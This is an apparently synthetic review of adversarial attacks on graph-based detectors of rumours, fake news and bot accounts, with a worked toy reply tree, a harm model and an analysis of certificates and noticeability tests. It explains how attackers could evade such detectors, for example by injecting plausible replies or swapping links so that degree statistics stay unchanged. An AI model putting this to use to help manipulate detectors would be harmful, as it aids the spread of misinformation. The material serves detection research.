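# Detectability of adversarial attacks on social graphs: broken propagation chains and plausible injected content

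## Social graphs, reply trees and the models that classify them

Social media platforms and researchers use automatic detectors to find rumours, fake news and bot accounts. Many detectors classify an item partly by its connections, such as who replied to a message, who shared an article or who follows an account. These connections form a social graph, which ordinary users can change by deleting a reply, sharing a post, or opening new accounts and writing from them. In an adversarial attack, someone changes the graph so that the detector misclassifies an item. Whether a defender can tell the altered graph from a genuine one depends on which part the attacker changed and on how the detector uses the graph to classify items.

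### Nodes, edges and features

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a social graph, the nodes are accounts or messages, and each edge represents an action such as following, sharing or replying. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. Software usually computes a message's features from its text.

In a follower graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges are follow relations. Bot detection relies heavily on these graphs because bot operators have learned to doctor their profiles and mix stolen genuine tweets with their own, which weakens detectors that look at one account at a time. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan et al., 2022) is a large follower-graph test set built around one million Twitter accounts, 139,943 of them labelled as bots. It also includes tweets, lists and hashtags as nodes, for a total of about 93 million nodes and 170 million edges.

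In a user-post sharing graph, each edge links an account to a news post it shared. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses this graph. Each account's features summarise the text of its past posts, so the features of a post's neighbours describe the sort of people who spread it.

A reply tree, also called a message propagation tree, contains a single source post and all the replies and reposts below it, each linked to the message it responds to. The detector classifies the tree as a whole, whereas in a follower or sharing graph it classifies individual nodes within one very large graph. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) makes a similar division between fake-news detectors that model how one story spread and those that model its wider social context, and notes that shares are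 a key part of both.

The examples from here on use a small invented tree. The source post s has eight direct replies, r1 to r8. Reply r1 has three replies, a1 to a3, and a1 has one reply, b1. The tree has 13 messages and 12 edges.

```
s
├── r1
│   ├── a1
│   │   └── b1
│   ├── a2
│   └── a3
├── r2
├── r3
├── r4
├── r5
├── r6
├── r7
└── r8
```

### One round of aggregation

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In a simpler notation than Wang and colleagues use, one round, or layer, looks like this:

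$$z_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(z_v \oplus \text{AGG}\{z_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

Here $z_v$ is the list of numbers that node $v$ holds before the round, and $z_v^{\text{new}}$ is the list it holds afterwards. Before the first round, the list consists of the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, the nodes that share an edge with it. AGG condenses the neighbours' lists into one, for instance by averaging. The operator $\oplus$ combines the result with $v$'s own list, either by adding the two or by joining them end to end, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts weights inside these steps until the predictions fit the known labels. Each round reaches one edge further, so after two rounds a node's list depends only on what lies within two edges of it.

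In a toy calculation on the example tree, every message has one feature, which is 1 if it expresses doubt about the source post and 0 if it does not. Messages a1, a2 and b1 express doubt. Information flows only upwards, from a reply to the message it answers, with averaging as AGG and no trained weights. After the first round, r1 holds its own 0 together with the average of its three replies, 2/3. The other seven direct replies have no replies of their own and hold zeros. In the second round, s averages over all eight direct replies and receives (2/3)/8, or about 0.083. The doubt under r1 therefore reaches the source post, but the seven unanswered replies dilute it. Message b1 is three edges away from s and would need a third round.

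### From a reply tree to one verdict

Most detectors for reply trees share a design that *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in general form. An encoder turns each message into features, and a GNN aggregates these along the links. A readout function then pools the features of all messages into one summary, from which the model computes the probabilities of "rumour" and "non-rumour". Pooling matters for deep replies such as b1, whose features may never reach s by aggregation but still enter the summary along with those of the other twelve messages.

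*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) presents BiGCN as the first use of graph convolutional networks, a simple and popular type of GNN, for rumour detection. Its features record which of 5,000 selected words occur in each message. BiGCN makes two passes over the reply tree, each with two rounds of aggregation. In the top-down pass, each message receives information from the message it answers, so b1 ends up with information from a1 and r1. In the bottom-up pass, each message receives information from its replies, so s ends up with information from r1 to r8 and from a1 to a3. After each round, BiGCN also appends the source post's list from the previous round to every message, because source posts tend to carry most of the content. It then averages over all messages in each pass, joins the two averages, and feeds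 them to a small ordinary neural network that outputs the class probabilities.

Bian and colleagues tested BiGCN on one collection of events from the Chinese platform Weibo and two from Twitter. It classified 96.1% of the Weibo events correctly, compared with 90.8% for an earlier tree-based network. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have four labels, it reached 88.6% and 88.0%, compared with 72.3% and 73.7% for the earlier network. Versions without the appended source post did worse. To keep the model from memorising particular trees, the researchers deleted a random 20% of the links at every training pass. This exposes BiGCN to some missing links, but random deletions are an easier test than deletions chosen by an attacker.

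Letting information flow both ways along every link, instead of using two separate passes, can make the replies' lists too similar. Cui and Jia (2026), in *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, trace this problem to the shape of the tree. All direct replies are two edges apart, by way of the source post, so two undirected rounds mix r1 to r8 with one another. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at two or three undirected rounds, depending on the dataset, and then fell. Their own detector uses no GNN. It cuts the tree into conversation chains such as r1, a1, b1 and feeds these to a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Results about attacks on GNNs may not apply to such a design.

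### Deleting links, adding links, adding messages

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the features of existing nodes, the edges between them, or the set of nodes. Altering features would mean rewriting existing posts, which Wang and colleagues consider unlikely for news posts. The other two types are edge perturbation, which adds or deletes links between existing nodes, and node injection, which *JANUS* (2025) defines as adding new nodes, with their own edges, that the attacker controls.

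In edge deletion, removing the link between s and r1 disconnects five messages (r1, a1, a2, a3 and b1) from the source post. In the toy calculation, the doubt that reaches s drops from 0.083 to zero. Whether the detector still counts these messages depends on how it collects its input. A program that starts at s and follows links misses them and pools eight messages instead of thirteen. A program that looks up every message in the conversation still pools all thirteen and loses only the information that would have crossed the missing link. BiGCN reduces this second kind of loss a little because it appends the source post to every message, whether or not a link leads there. Deleting the link between s and r8 has far less effect because r8 has no replies.

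Edge insertion joins two messages that already exist. If an extra link makes a1 an answer to r8 as well as to r1, r8 gains information from a1 and b1 in the upward direction, and a1 and b1 gain information from r8 in the downward direction. The doubt at s rises because a1 counts along two routes. But a1 now has two parents, and a tree of 13 messages can only have 12 edges, so counting the edges reveals the change. Moving a1 from r1 to r8, with one deletion and one insertion, would keep the count right. Sharing graphs have no such rule, and an insertion there is just an account sharing one more post. If an account with a long record of sharing true stories shares a false one, aggregation pulls the false story's list towards those of the true ones. Wang and colleagues base their attack on this effect.

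Node injection adds a message, say n1, as a ninth direct reply to s. Every original link stays in place, and the result is an ordinary tree with 14 messages and 13 edges. The new message contributes its own features to s and to the pooled summary, and it reduces each genuine message's share of the average from 1/13 to 1/14.

| Change to the example tree | Messages | Edges | Still a tree? | Doubt reaching s |
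|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 12 | Yes | 0.083 |
| Delete s–r8 | 13 | 11 | No, r8 stands alone | 0.095 |
| Delete s–r1 | 13 | 11 | No, five messages break off | 0 |
| Insert r8–a1 | 13 | 13 | No, a1 has two parents | 0.208 |
| Inject n1 (no doubt) under s | 14 | 13 | Yes | 0.074 |

An attacker cannot always make all of these changes. Wang and colleagues allow only added shares in their experiments, because the platform's database may keep a record of deleted shares. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls injection more practical than tampering with the original graph, which seems right for social media, where anyone can post a reply but nobody can easily re-link other people's replies. Opinion on reply trees has shifted. In 2023 Wang and colleagues dismissed them as a target, arguing that an attacker would need many accounts and that simple outlier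 checks would catch the result. Zhang and colleagues, however, defend against messages injected into reply trees, and require every injected message to have exactly one parent so that the structure remains a tree.

### When the attacker acts, how much, and with what knowledge

An evasion attack alters the data that a detector classifies after it has been trained on clean data. In the example tree, the attacker adds n1 before the trained detector classifies the conversation. A poisoning attack puts altered data into the training set. In the example, the detector would be trained on a set that includes the tree with n1 already added.

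Experiments give the attacker a budget, which is the maximum number of changes allowed. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) counts changed edges and changed feature values against a single limit. With a budget of one change, an older attack, Nettack, made a standard graph convolutional network misclassify 29.6% of the target nodes by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. The graph was Cora, a network of scientific papers, and the targets were nodes the model had classified correctly before the attack, so these figures should not be taken as estimates for a social platform.

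Attack budgets are hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues limit accounts and new shares separately, while Zhang and colleagues allow up to 50 added messages per tree. Zhang's Weibo trees hold 816 posts on average, so 50 more is an increase of about 6%, but the smallest hold only ten, and 50 more could make them six times as large. A fixed budget alone is therefore little guide to whether anyone would notice the attack, which has to be assessed with statistical tests.

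Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and training data. This is seldom realistic, but it gives the worst case. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, but definitions otherwise vary. Jin and colleagues let a black-box attacker see the graph and its features and query the model for its outputs, but not see the training labels. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) notes how much the definitions vary and uses a stricter one that allows no queries. Many papers define a grey-box setting in between. For Ngo and colleagues, a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels and can train a stand-in model to practise on, while Wang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the type of GNN but none of its weights. Success rates are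 therefore hard to interpret without checking which definition a paper uses.

### What real reply trees look like

Rumouts' reply trees tend to be shallow rather than long chains from person to person. In *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, Cui and Jia (2025) counted the replies at each level in four labelled rumour datasets and in two much larger unlabelled ones, UWeibo and UTwitter, which have more than 200,000 source posts each. The table compares their averages with the example tree. Its last column, the share of direct replies that have replies of their own, is derived from their counts.

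| Dataset | Replies per source post | Direct replies | Second level | Deeper | Direct replies with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 803.5 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 9.7% |
| DRWeibo | 61.8 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Twitter15 | 50.2 | 71% | 12% | 17% | 10.4% |
| Twitter16 | 49.1 | 64% | 12% | 24% | 10.8% |
| UWeibo | 50.5 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| UTwitter | 82.5 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 16% |
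| Example tree | 12 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 12.5% |

Most people reply directly to the source post, and around nine in ten of those replies get no answer. Cui and Jia attribute this to users' habits and to platforms sorting replies by popularity, which directs attention to a few threads. The example tree is much smaller than the real ones but has about the same proportions.

The data come from popular posts, and values vary widely around the averages. Versions of a dataset also differ. For example, Bian and colleagues report 223 posts per event in Twitter15, more than four times the count in the table. A tree's shape affects how well detectors work even without an attack. *Epidemiology-informed Network for Robust Rumor Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two graph-based detectors on trees of different depths and found that neither was consistently better. Shallow trees contain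 few interactions to learn from, while deep ones mix many conflicting opinions.

Cui and Jia removed growing shares of the unanswered direct replies from the four labelled datasets and ran BiGCN on what remained. Accuracy held steady and in some cases improved. An attacker who cuts off messages like r2 to r8 should therefore gain little, and cutting the one link that connects a whole discussion to the rest of the tree is more promising. An injected direct reply that nobody answers is structurally inconspicuous, because such replies are the most common kind of message in a reply tree, but it sits where genuine messages seem to matter least. The result doesn't show that such an injection is harmless, since the experiment removed ordinary replies and did not test adding ones written to mislead.

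## Why it matters whether an attack can be detected

Researchers who design attacks on graphs usually require the attacks to be hard to notice. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason, which is that defenders would otherwise detect the attack easily and avoid the harm. This argument has three premises.

1. Defenders inspect their data for signs of an attack.
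2. They can remove what they find, or discount it by leaving it online but keeping it out of the detector's input.
3. They act early enough to prevent most of the harm.

If all three hold, the harm from an attack depends on both its raw strength (the share of predictions it flips) and its chance of passing inspection, so a weaker attack can do more damage than a stronger one if it is harder to detect.

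### Strength and survival

Suppose an attacker wants to protect 100 false stories that a detector currently flags. Attack A flips the prediction for 80 of them, but defenders catch it 90% of the time. Attack B flips only 40, and defenders catch it 20% of the time. If catching an attack prevents all its harm, and defenders catch successful attacks as often as failed ones, A leaves 8 stories doing harm and B leaves 32.

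Often, though, some of the harm comes before detection. Let $s$ be the number of stories flipped, $d$ the chance that defenders catch the attack, and $q$ the share of a story's harm that occurs before they act. The expected harm, counted in whole stories, is

$$H = s\,(1 - d + dq)$$

This gives 8 + 72q for A and 32 + 8q for B. These are equal when q = 24/64 = 0.375, and A does more harm when q is higher.

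| Share of harm before detection (q) | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.375 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 36 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |

Using the same q for both attacks favours A, because A is more conspicuous and defenders will probably find it sooner. With separate values, A does more harm when $q_A$ exceeds $1/3 + q_B/9$. That threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.44 for any $q_B$, so the comparison depends mostly on how quickly defenders detect A.

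The attacker could also repeat A. Five independent attempts on one story give a 34% chance that at least one works and escapes detection, slightly higher than the chance for a single attempt with B. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a social media site might ban someone after a single prohibited upload.

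### Testing the premises

The first premise comes from research on images, where a person can compare the altered picture with the original, but nobody inspects a social graph that way. A moderator can read a thread of thirteen messages, and users can report a strange reply, but neither sees the numbers that a GNN aggregates, and no one can read through a follower graph as large as TwiBot-22. Jo and colleagues note that whether two graphs "look similar" is vague and subjective. In practice, defenders inspect a graph by running software that computes some statistic, so whether they can detect an attack depends on which test they run. The simple outlier checks that Wang and colleagues expected to protect reply trees may well catch an attacker who ignores the checks. But Jo and colleagues adjusted an attack to score well on four common tests, and it lost almost none of its strength.

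The second premise has some experimental support. Jo and colleagues trained a model to score how suspicious each link is, then deleted the most suspicious links before classifying the nodes. This improved accuracy on attacked graphs, even for GNNs already designed to resist attacks. With those GNNs, it beat the best competing filter by up to 12.4%.

However, false alarms also do harm. In the example tree, injecting n1 lowered the doubt at the source post only slightly, to 0.074. If the defender mistakenly discounts the genuine reply a1 without an attack, the doubt falls to 0.063, so the mistake distorts the detector's input more than the attack did. If the platform also deletes a1, it silences a user who was right to doubt the rumour. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in email, where losing an important message does more harm than letting a spam message through. Because attacks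 are rare, even an accurate test can flag many genuine messages. Discounting is gentler than deletion, since a wrongly suspected user can go on posting. Neither helps against a deleted link, which the defender can restore only with a record of where it was.

The third premise is the weakest for fast rumours. If most readers see a false story in its first few hours, an attack that delays the flag for those hours has done most of its damage, even if it is obvious the next day. When q is close to 1, the attacker should choose strength and ignore stealth. A bot operator who needs months to build up an account's following does need stealth, because an early ban destroys most of the account's value. Poisoning gives defenders more time, since altered training data does no harm until someone trains a detector on it. A check before training can therefore prevent all the harm, but if it misses the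 attack, the damage lasts until someone retrains the detector on clean data. Estimating q for a real platform would require its records of when people saw a story and when moderators acted.

Late detection still has some value. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a recognisable distribution of inputs, and the defender can train a new model on samples from it. Retraining fails against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, because the attacker changes the procedure whenever the model changes.

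### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that cite security as the reason for defending classifiers, mostly of images, against very small changes to their inputs. They asked which real attackers would accept such a restriction, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attackers receive an original input and may only make changes that no human could notice. Less restricted attackers must preserve the input's content, submit something that looks unsuspicious, or include some payload. The least restricted attackers can submit anything.

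They found plausible attackers for every rule except the tightest. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers are on the streamer's side. Spammers compose images from scratch, so their images don't have to resemble an original. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than using subtle stickers and works every time.

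An attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Even BiGCN misclassified about 4% of the Weibo events with no attacker present, so someone with a large supply of false stories could post them all and count on the detector to miss some. Many of the defences in the survey increased errors on ordinary images, which made them more vulnerable to this attack.

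For social graphs, the objection applies more to tight limits on how much an attacker may change than to the requirement that content be plausible. An injected reply has no original to compare it with, so the strictest rule doesn't apply. The closest applicable rule is that the reply must look unsuspicious, which matters only if someone checks it in time. The rumour itself must keep its content, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing by protecting it.

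Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less distinguishable attack may go undetected for longer and gives the attacker better deniability. In the calculation above, that means a lower d or a higher q. Stealth can therefore be worth some sacrifice even when an attack would work without it, and how much it is worth depends on the defender.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of it. He regards research on small changes as basic research that may help security later. He also argues that the number of errors on ordinary test data is a poor guide to security, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by several models. The trade-off should therefore reflect how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended image model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed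 type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, catherio (2019) defends this research differently, treating small-change attacks as a proof of concept. The argument is that such attacks are easy to find, so any system whose safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes is unsafe. This seems right, but many attack papers claim more. The argument shows that a rumour detector can fail badly, not whether anyone would choose to make it fail that way.

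### Could a robust model make detection unnecessary?

If an attack cannot change the prediction, defenders have much less reason to look for it. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set of changes can alter a model's prediction for a given input. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, introduced certificates for changes to a graph's links. They divide the possible links into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot touch, and fragile ones, which the attacker may add or delete. A local budget limits the changes at each node, and a global budget limits the total. If $Q$ is the set of graphs the attacker can produce, the worst-case margin for a node $t$ with predicted class $y$ is

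$$m^*(t) = \min_{\tilde{G} \in Q}\; \min_{c \neq y}\; \big(\text{score}_y(t) - \text{score}_c(t)\big)$$

If the margin is positive, class $y$ keeps the highest score in every graph in $Q$. Twenty fragile links allow about a million graphs, and each further link doubles the number, so checking them one by one is impractical. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this by restricting the method to models whose scores depend linearly on PageRank, a measure of how often a random walker visits each node. With local budgets alone, they can compute the margin exactly and efficiently. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so they compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A node with a positive bound is safe, but one with a negative bound may or may not be.

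A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change only while the number of changes to the graph stays within a set budget. If the budget is ten changes, an eleventh may flip the prediction. The certificate also does not show that the original prediction was correct.

More recent certificates use voting. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides a graph into many subgraphs, classifies each one separately and takes the majority verdict. It assigns links to subgraphs so that one changed link can affect at most one vote. Suppose 46 of 61 subgraphs vote "rumour" and 15 vote "non-rumour". Fifteen changed links can at worst narrow the vote to 31 to 30, so the verdict cannot change, but a sixteenth could reverse it. In a second version, all of a node's outgoing links go into the same subgraph, so an injected account can affect only one vote, however many links it creates.

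In tests where the attacker could change links, nodes and features, Li and Wang could guarantee correct results for about 70% of nodes against 200 changes. In classifying whole graphs, the task closest to classifying reply trees, they could guarantee correct results for about 60% of graphs against ten changes, and the largest certificate covered 25 changes. With a standard graph convolutional network, the voting lowered ordinary accuracy by at most six percentage points.

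These limits are small compared with the 50 injected messages per tree that Zhang and colleagues allow. Li and Wang's main tests used graphs of molecules and proteins that averaged 16 to 284 nodes, so the limits may not carry over directly. But voting is unfavourable for small trees, because withstanding 50 changed votes requires at least 100 subgraphs, and a tree with 50 links would leave at least half of the subgraphs without any links.

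Robustness to poisoning is even harder to certify. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard: a certificate against link changes is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than a model that ignores links, since that model's predictions stay the same however many links change. The certificate in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) guaranteed lower accuracy than the model that ignores links on every dataset where Gosch and colleagues compared them.

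Accuracy falls because splitting the training graph's links into hundreds of groups leaves almost none in each, so a GNN has little to aggregate. Gosch and colleagues therefore add artificial links within each group between nodes that a preliminary model confidently assigns to the same class. With 800 groups, this brought accuracy without an attack back to between 70% and 80% in most cases, with guarantees above the minimum standard. The method relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other, and adding the links takes too much computation on large graphs. On the smaller datasets, a certificate covering both links and training labels guaranteed hardly any accuracy against even one change.

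Some certificates cover different kinds of changes. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes a way to check whether a graph's predicted class stays the same when every node feature may vary within a small range but the links between nodes stay fixed. On a reply tree, this would cover slight shifts in the numbers that represent each message, but not an extra reply.

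So detection is still needed, and it could complement certificates. A certificate protects against attacks up to some size, and detection could catch larger ones, which are usually easier to see. At present there seems to be a gap between the attack sizes that the two cover. On Cora-ML, one of Li and Wang's test graphs, 200 changes amount to 2.4% of the links. On the similar Cora graph, Jo and colleagues found that four common tests missed carefully chosen additions until these exceeded 10% of the original links.

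### The defender's question and the researcher's

A defender wants to know how much harm attacks will do on a particular platform, which depends on s, d and q together. For researchers, a limit on noticeability also makes robustness tests fair. If the attacker may change anything, a changed prediction proves little about robustness, because the correct answer may have changed too. Gilmer and colleagues explain that limits on the size of changes served this purpose in image research. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers know the correct answer without relabelling the picture.

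With social data, changes to the graph are often less likely to change the correct label. A false story stays false whoever shares it, and an automated account is still a bot after it gains a thousand followers. Researchers could allow large changes to the links around such items and still know the correct label. A limit on how noticeable an attack can be is therefore mainly useful for comparing attacks on equal terms, and staying within it is weak evidence that a platform would miss the attack.

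*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* distinguishes research problems from real-world threats and notes that machine-learning experts usually know the difference, but journalists and policymakers often miss it. In slides for a talk on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) says of research that he does not care whether a defence is robust, only whether the field learns something new. He also urges researchers to attack real systems such as content filters, where an attacker can make only a few queries and does not know the model.

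The two purposes also require testing against different attackers. A fair test of a defence needs an attacker who knows how it works, because weaker tests have repeatedly made defences look stronger than they were. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposals that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported. A platform's most likely attacker may know far less and flood a thread with crude replies. A defence that passes the researchers' test but makes more mistakes on ordinary posts could leave that platform worse off.

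## How the noticeability of an attack is measured

An attack's noticeability is how well a specified test distinguishes the attacked graph, or its altered parts, from genuine data. Many papers call an attack "unnoticeable" after checking it with a single test, which leaves open who would try to detect it, what they would compare the graph with, and whether they would examine the whole graph, a node or an edge.

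Jo and colleagues point out that attack designers use noticeability measures to check their own attacks, so a low score means little unless defenders would use the same measure.

Most published tests compare the attacked graph with the original, which researchers can do because they ran the attack and have both. A platform has only the current graph and perhaps some older copies, so it can compare a reply tree with other reply trees, but not with the same tree as it would have looked without the attack.

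Noticeability also depends on whether a test examines the whole graph, a single account or individual links. Suppose an account with three links gains five more in a network of 5,000 links. This adds only 0.1% to the network's links and hardly affects any statistic of the whole graph, but the account's jump from three links to eight is conspicuous to anyone who knows its history. To undo the attack, a defender must also identify which five of the eight links are new, which only a test of individual links can do.

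### Counting the changes

The simplest measure is the number of changes, which papers limit with a budget $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

$X_{ui}$ is 1 if node $u$ has feature $i$ (for instance, if a message contains a certain word) and 0 if not. $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share a link and 0 if not. Primes mark the values in the attacked graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced Nettack with this limit in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, but argued that limiting the number of changes might not be enough to keep the graph realistic, especially with a large budget.

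The number of changes doesn't show where they are. In the example tree, deleting s–r8 counts the same as deleting s–r1, although deleting s–r1 does far more damage. A count for the whole graph also doesn't show whether the changes are concentrated around a few nodes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) notes that a 5% budget on the Cora citation network allows 263 changed links, which the attacker may place anywhere. Most nodes in real networks have only a few links, so even a small budget can replace all of a node's neighbours.

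### Comparing degree distributions

A node's degree is its number of links. In many networks, the share of nodes with degree $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. Nettack's structural test checks whether one power law describes the degrees before and after the attack about as well as two separate ones do. It first estimates $\alpha$ for each graph:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

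The sum covers the $n$ nodes whose degree $d_i$ is at least $d_{\min}$. With $d_{\min} = 1$, the example tree has an $\alpha$ of 1.99, and injecting n1 under s raises it to 2.00. The test then computes a log-likelihood $\ell$, which measures how well a fitted power law explains a set of degrees, for the original graph $G$, the attacked graph $G'$ and the two sets of degrees pooled together:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(G) + \ell(G') - \ell(\text{pooled})\big]$$

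If the two graphs have the same degrees, $\Lambda$ is zero. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because an attacked graph is a copy of the original with a few changes, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 0.004 about 95% of the time, and an ordinary test at the 5% level would reject only above 3.84, nearly a thousand times higher. Zügner and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, reasoning that someone looking for manipulation would accept many false alarms to miss less of it.

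Nettack's constraint kept the degree distribution closer to the original in experiments, and the attack still worked. When Nettack could change both links and features, it needed about three changes to make a simplified stand-in model misclassify a target.

The test cannot detect changes that leave every node's degree the same. Gosch and colleagues describe a simple way to make such changes, which is to replace two links, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j, so that each node keeps its number of links. By repeating this on well-chosen pairs, an attacker could turn a network in which similar nodes link to each other into one in which dissimilar nodes do, without changing the degree distribution. Gosch and colleagues also note that not all real networks follow a power law, as the test assumes they do.

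### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no power law. For any number computed for each node, let $F(k)$ be the share of nodes in the original graph with a value of at most $k$, and $F'(k)$ the same share in the attacked graph. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_k |F(k) - F'(k)|$$

Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, apply the test to degrees and to local clustering coefficients, and count an attack as unnoticeable if neither test finds a significant difference at the 5% level. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. The attack, also called Structack, uses no features or labels. It adds links between poorly connected nodes in distant parts of the graph, which should disturb both distributions.

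The Structack paper then raised the number of changed links step by step and recorded the highest rate at which each attack passed both tests. On Cora, this was 7.5% for PGD, which uses the target model's gradients to choose links, and 2.5% for links added at random. PGD was therefore harder to notice by this measure, and it also did more damage. At a rate of 5%, it lowered accuracy on Cora from 83.4% to 75.2%, while random links lowered it to 80.6%. Structack passed only up to 1% on Cora. Its main accuracy results use a rate of 5%, at which it would have failed at least one of these tests on every dataset.

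The result also depends on graph size. With $n$ nodes before the attack and $m$ after it, a difference is significant at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$, so the test becomes more sensitive as the graph grows. On Pubmed, a citation network with almost 20,000 nodes, no attack passed above 1%.

The tests have the opposite problem on reply trees, where they can miss a large attack. The average Weibo tree in Zhang and colleagues' data has 816 posts. If an attacker adds their maximum of 50 messages as direct replies that nobody answers, $D$ for the degrees cannot exceed 0.06, whatever the tree's shape, and significance requires about 0.066. The clustering test cannot detect any attack that leaves the graph a tree, because a tree contains no triangles and every clustering coefficient therefore stays at zero.

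Hussain and colleagues also point out that real networks constantly gain and lose links, and that comparing a "clean" graph with an "attacked" one does not account for these changes. They suggest using models of network growth or datasets that record when each link appeared.

### Degree assortativity

Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, define it, for an undirected graph, as

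$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,j} ij\,(M_{ij} - a_i a_j)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the share of link ends that join a node of degree $i$ to one of degree $j$, $a_i$ is the share of link ends at nodes of degree $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the degrees found at link ends. Their measure, Degree Assortativity Change (DAC), is the average absolute change in $r$ over a set of attacks, divided by the original $r$.

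A very damaging attack can have a tiny DAC. On Reddit, a graph with 11.7 million links, the attack by Li and colleagues reduced a standard graph convolutional network's accuracy on the targets from 93.6% to 5.4%, with a DAC of 0.00025%. A few dozen or a few hundred links around one target can hardly shift an average over millions. Li and colleagues computed DAC after the attacks rather than using it to limit them, and they give no threshold above which a defender should be suspicious. Because DAC divides by $r$, it can also be large for a trivial change if the original $r$ is close to zero.

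The table shows these measures for the example tree. In the last row, b1 and a3 swap places, so b1 answers r1 and a3 answers a1.

| Change to the example tree | Doubt reaching s | D for degrees | Assortativity r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Delete s–r8 | 0.095 | 0.077 | −0.68 |
| Delete s–r1 | 0 | 0.077 | −0.72 |
| Insert r8–a1 | 0.208 | 0.077 | −0.68 |
| Inject n1 under s | 0.074 | 0.071 | −0.70 |
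| Swap b1 and a3 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.69 |

In a tree this small, $D$ would have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. It is the same for the deletion that removes all the doubt and the deletion that has little effect. The swap raises the doubt by half but changes neither measure, and the result is still a proper tree. Ordinary users could not make this swap, but it shows how little these statistics constrain a graph.

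### Which words occur together

Nettack can also change features, so Zügner and colleagues added a test for them. In their data, a feature records whether a word occurs in a paper's abstract. The test builds a second graph in which the nodes are words, and links two words if they have occurred together anywhere in the original data. Adding word $i$ to a node that already contains the set of words $S$ is acceptable if

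$$p(i \mid S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \tau$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have occurred together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have occurred with $j$. The formula gives the probability of reaching $i$ by picking one of the node's words at random and then moving to a random word linked to it. The threshold $\tau$ is half the highest possible value for that node.

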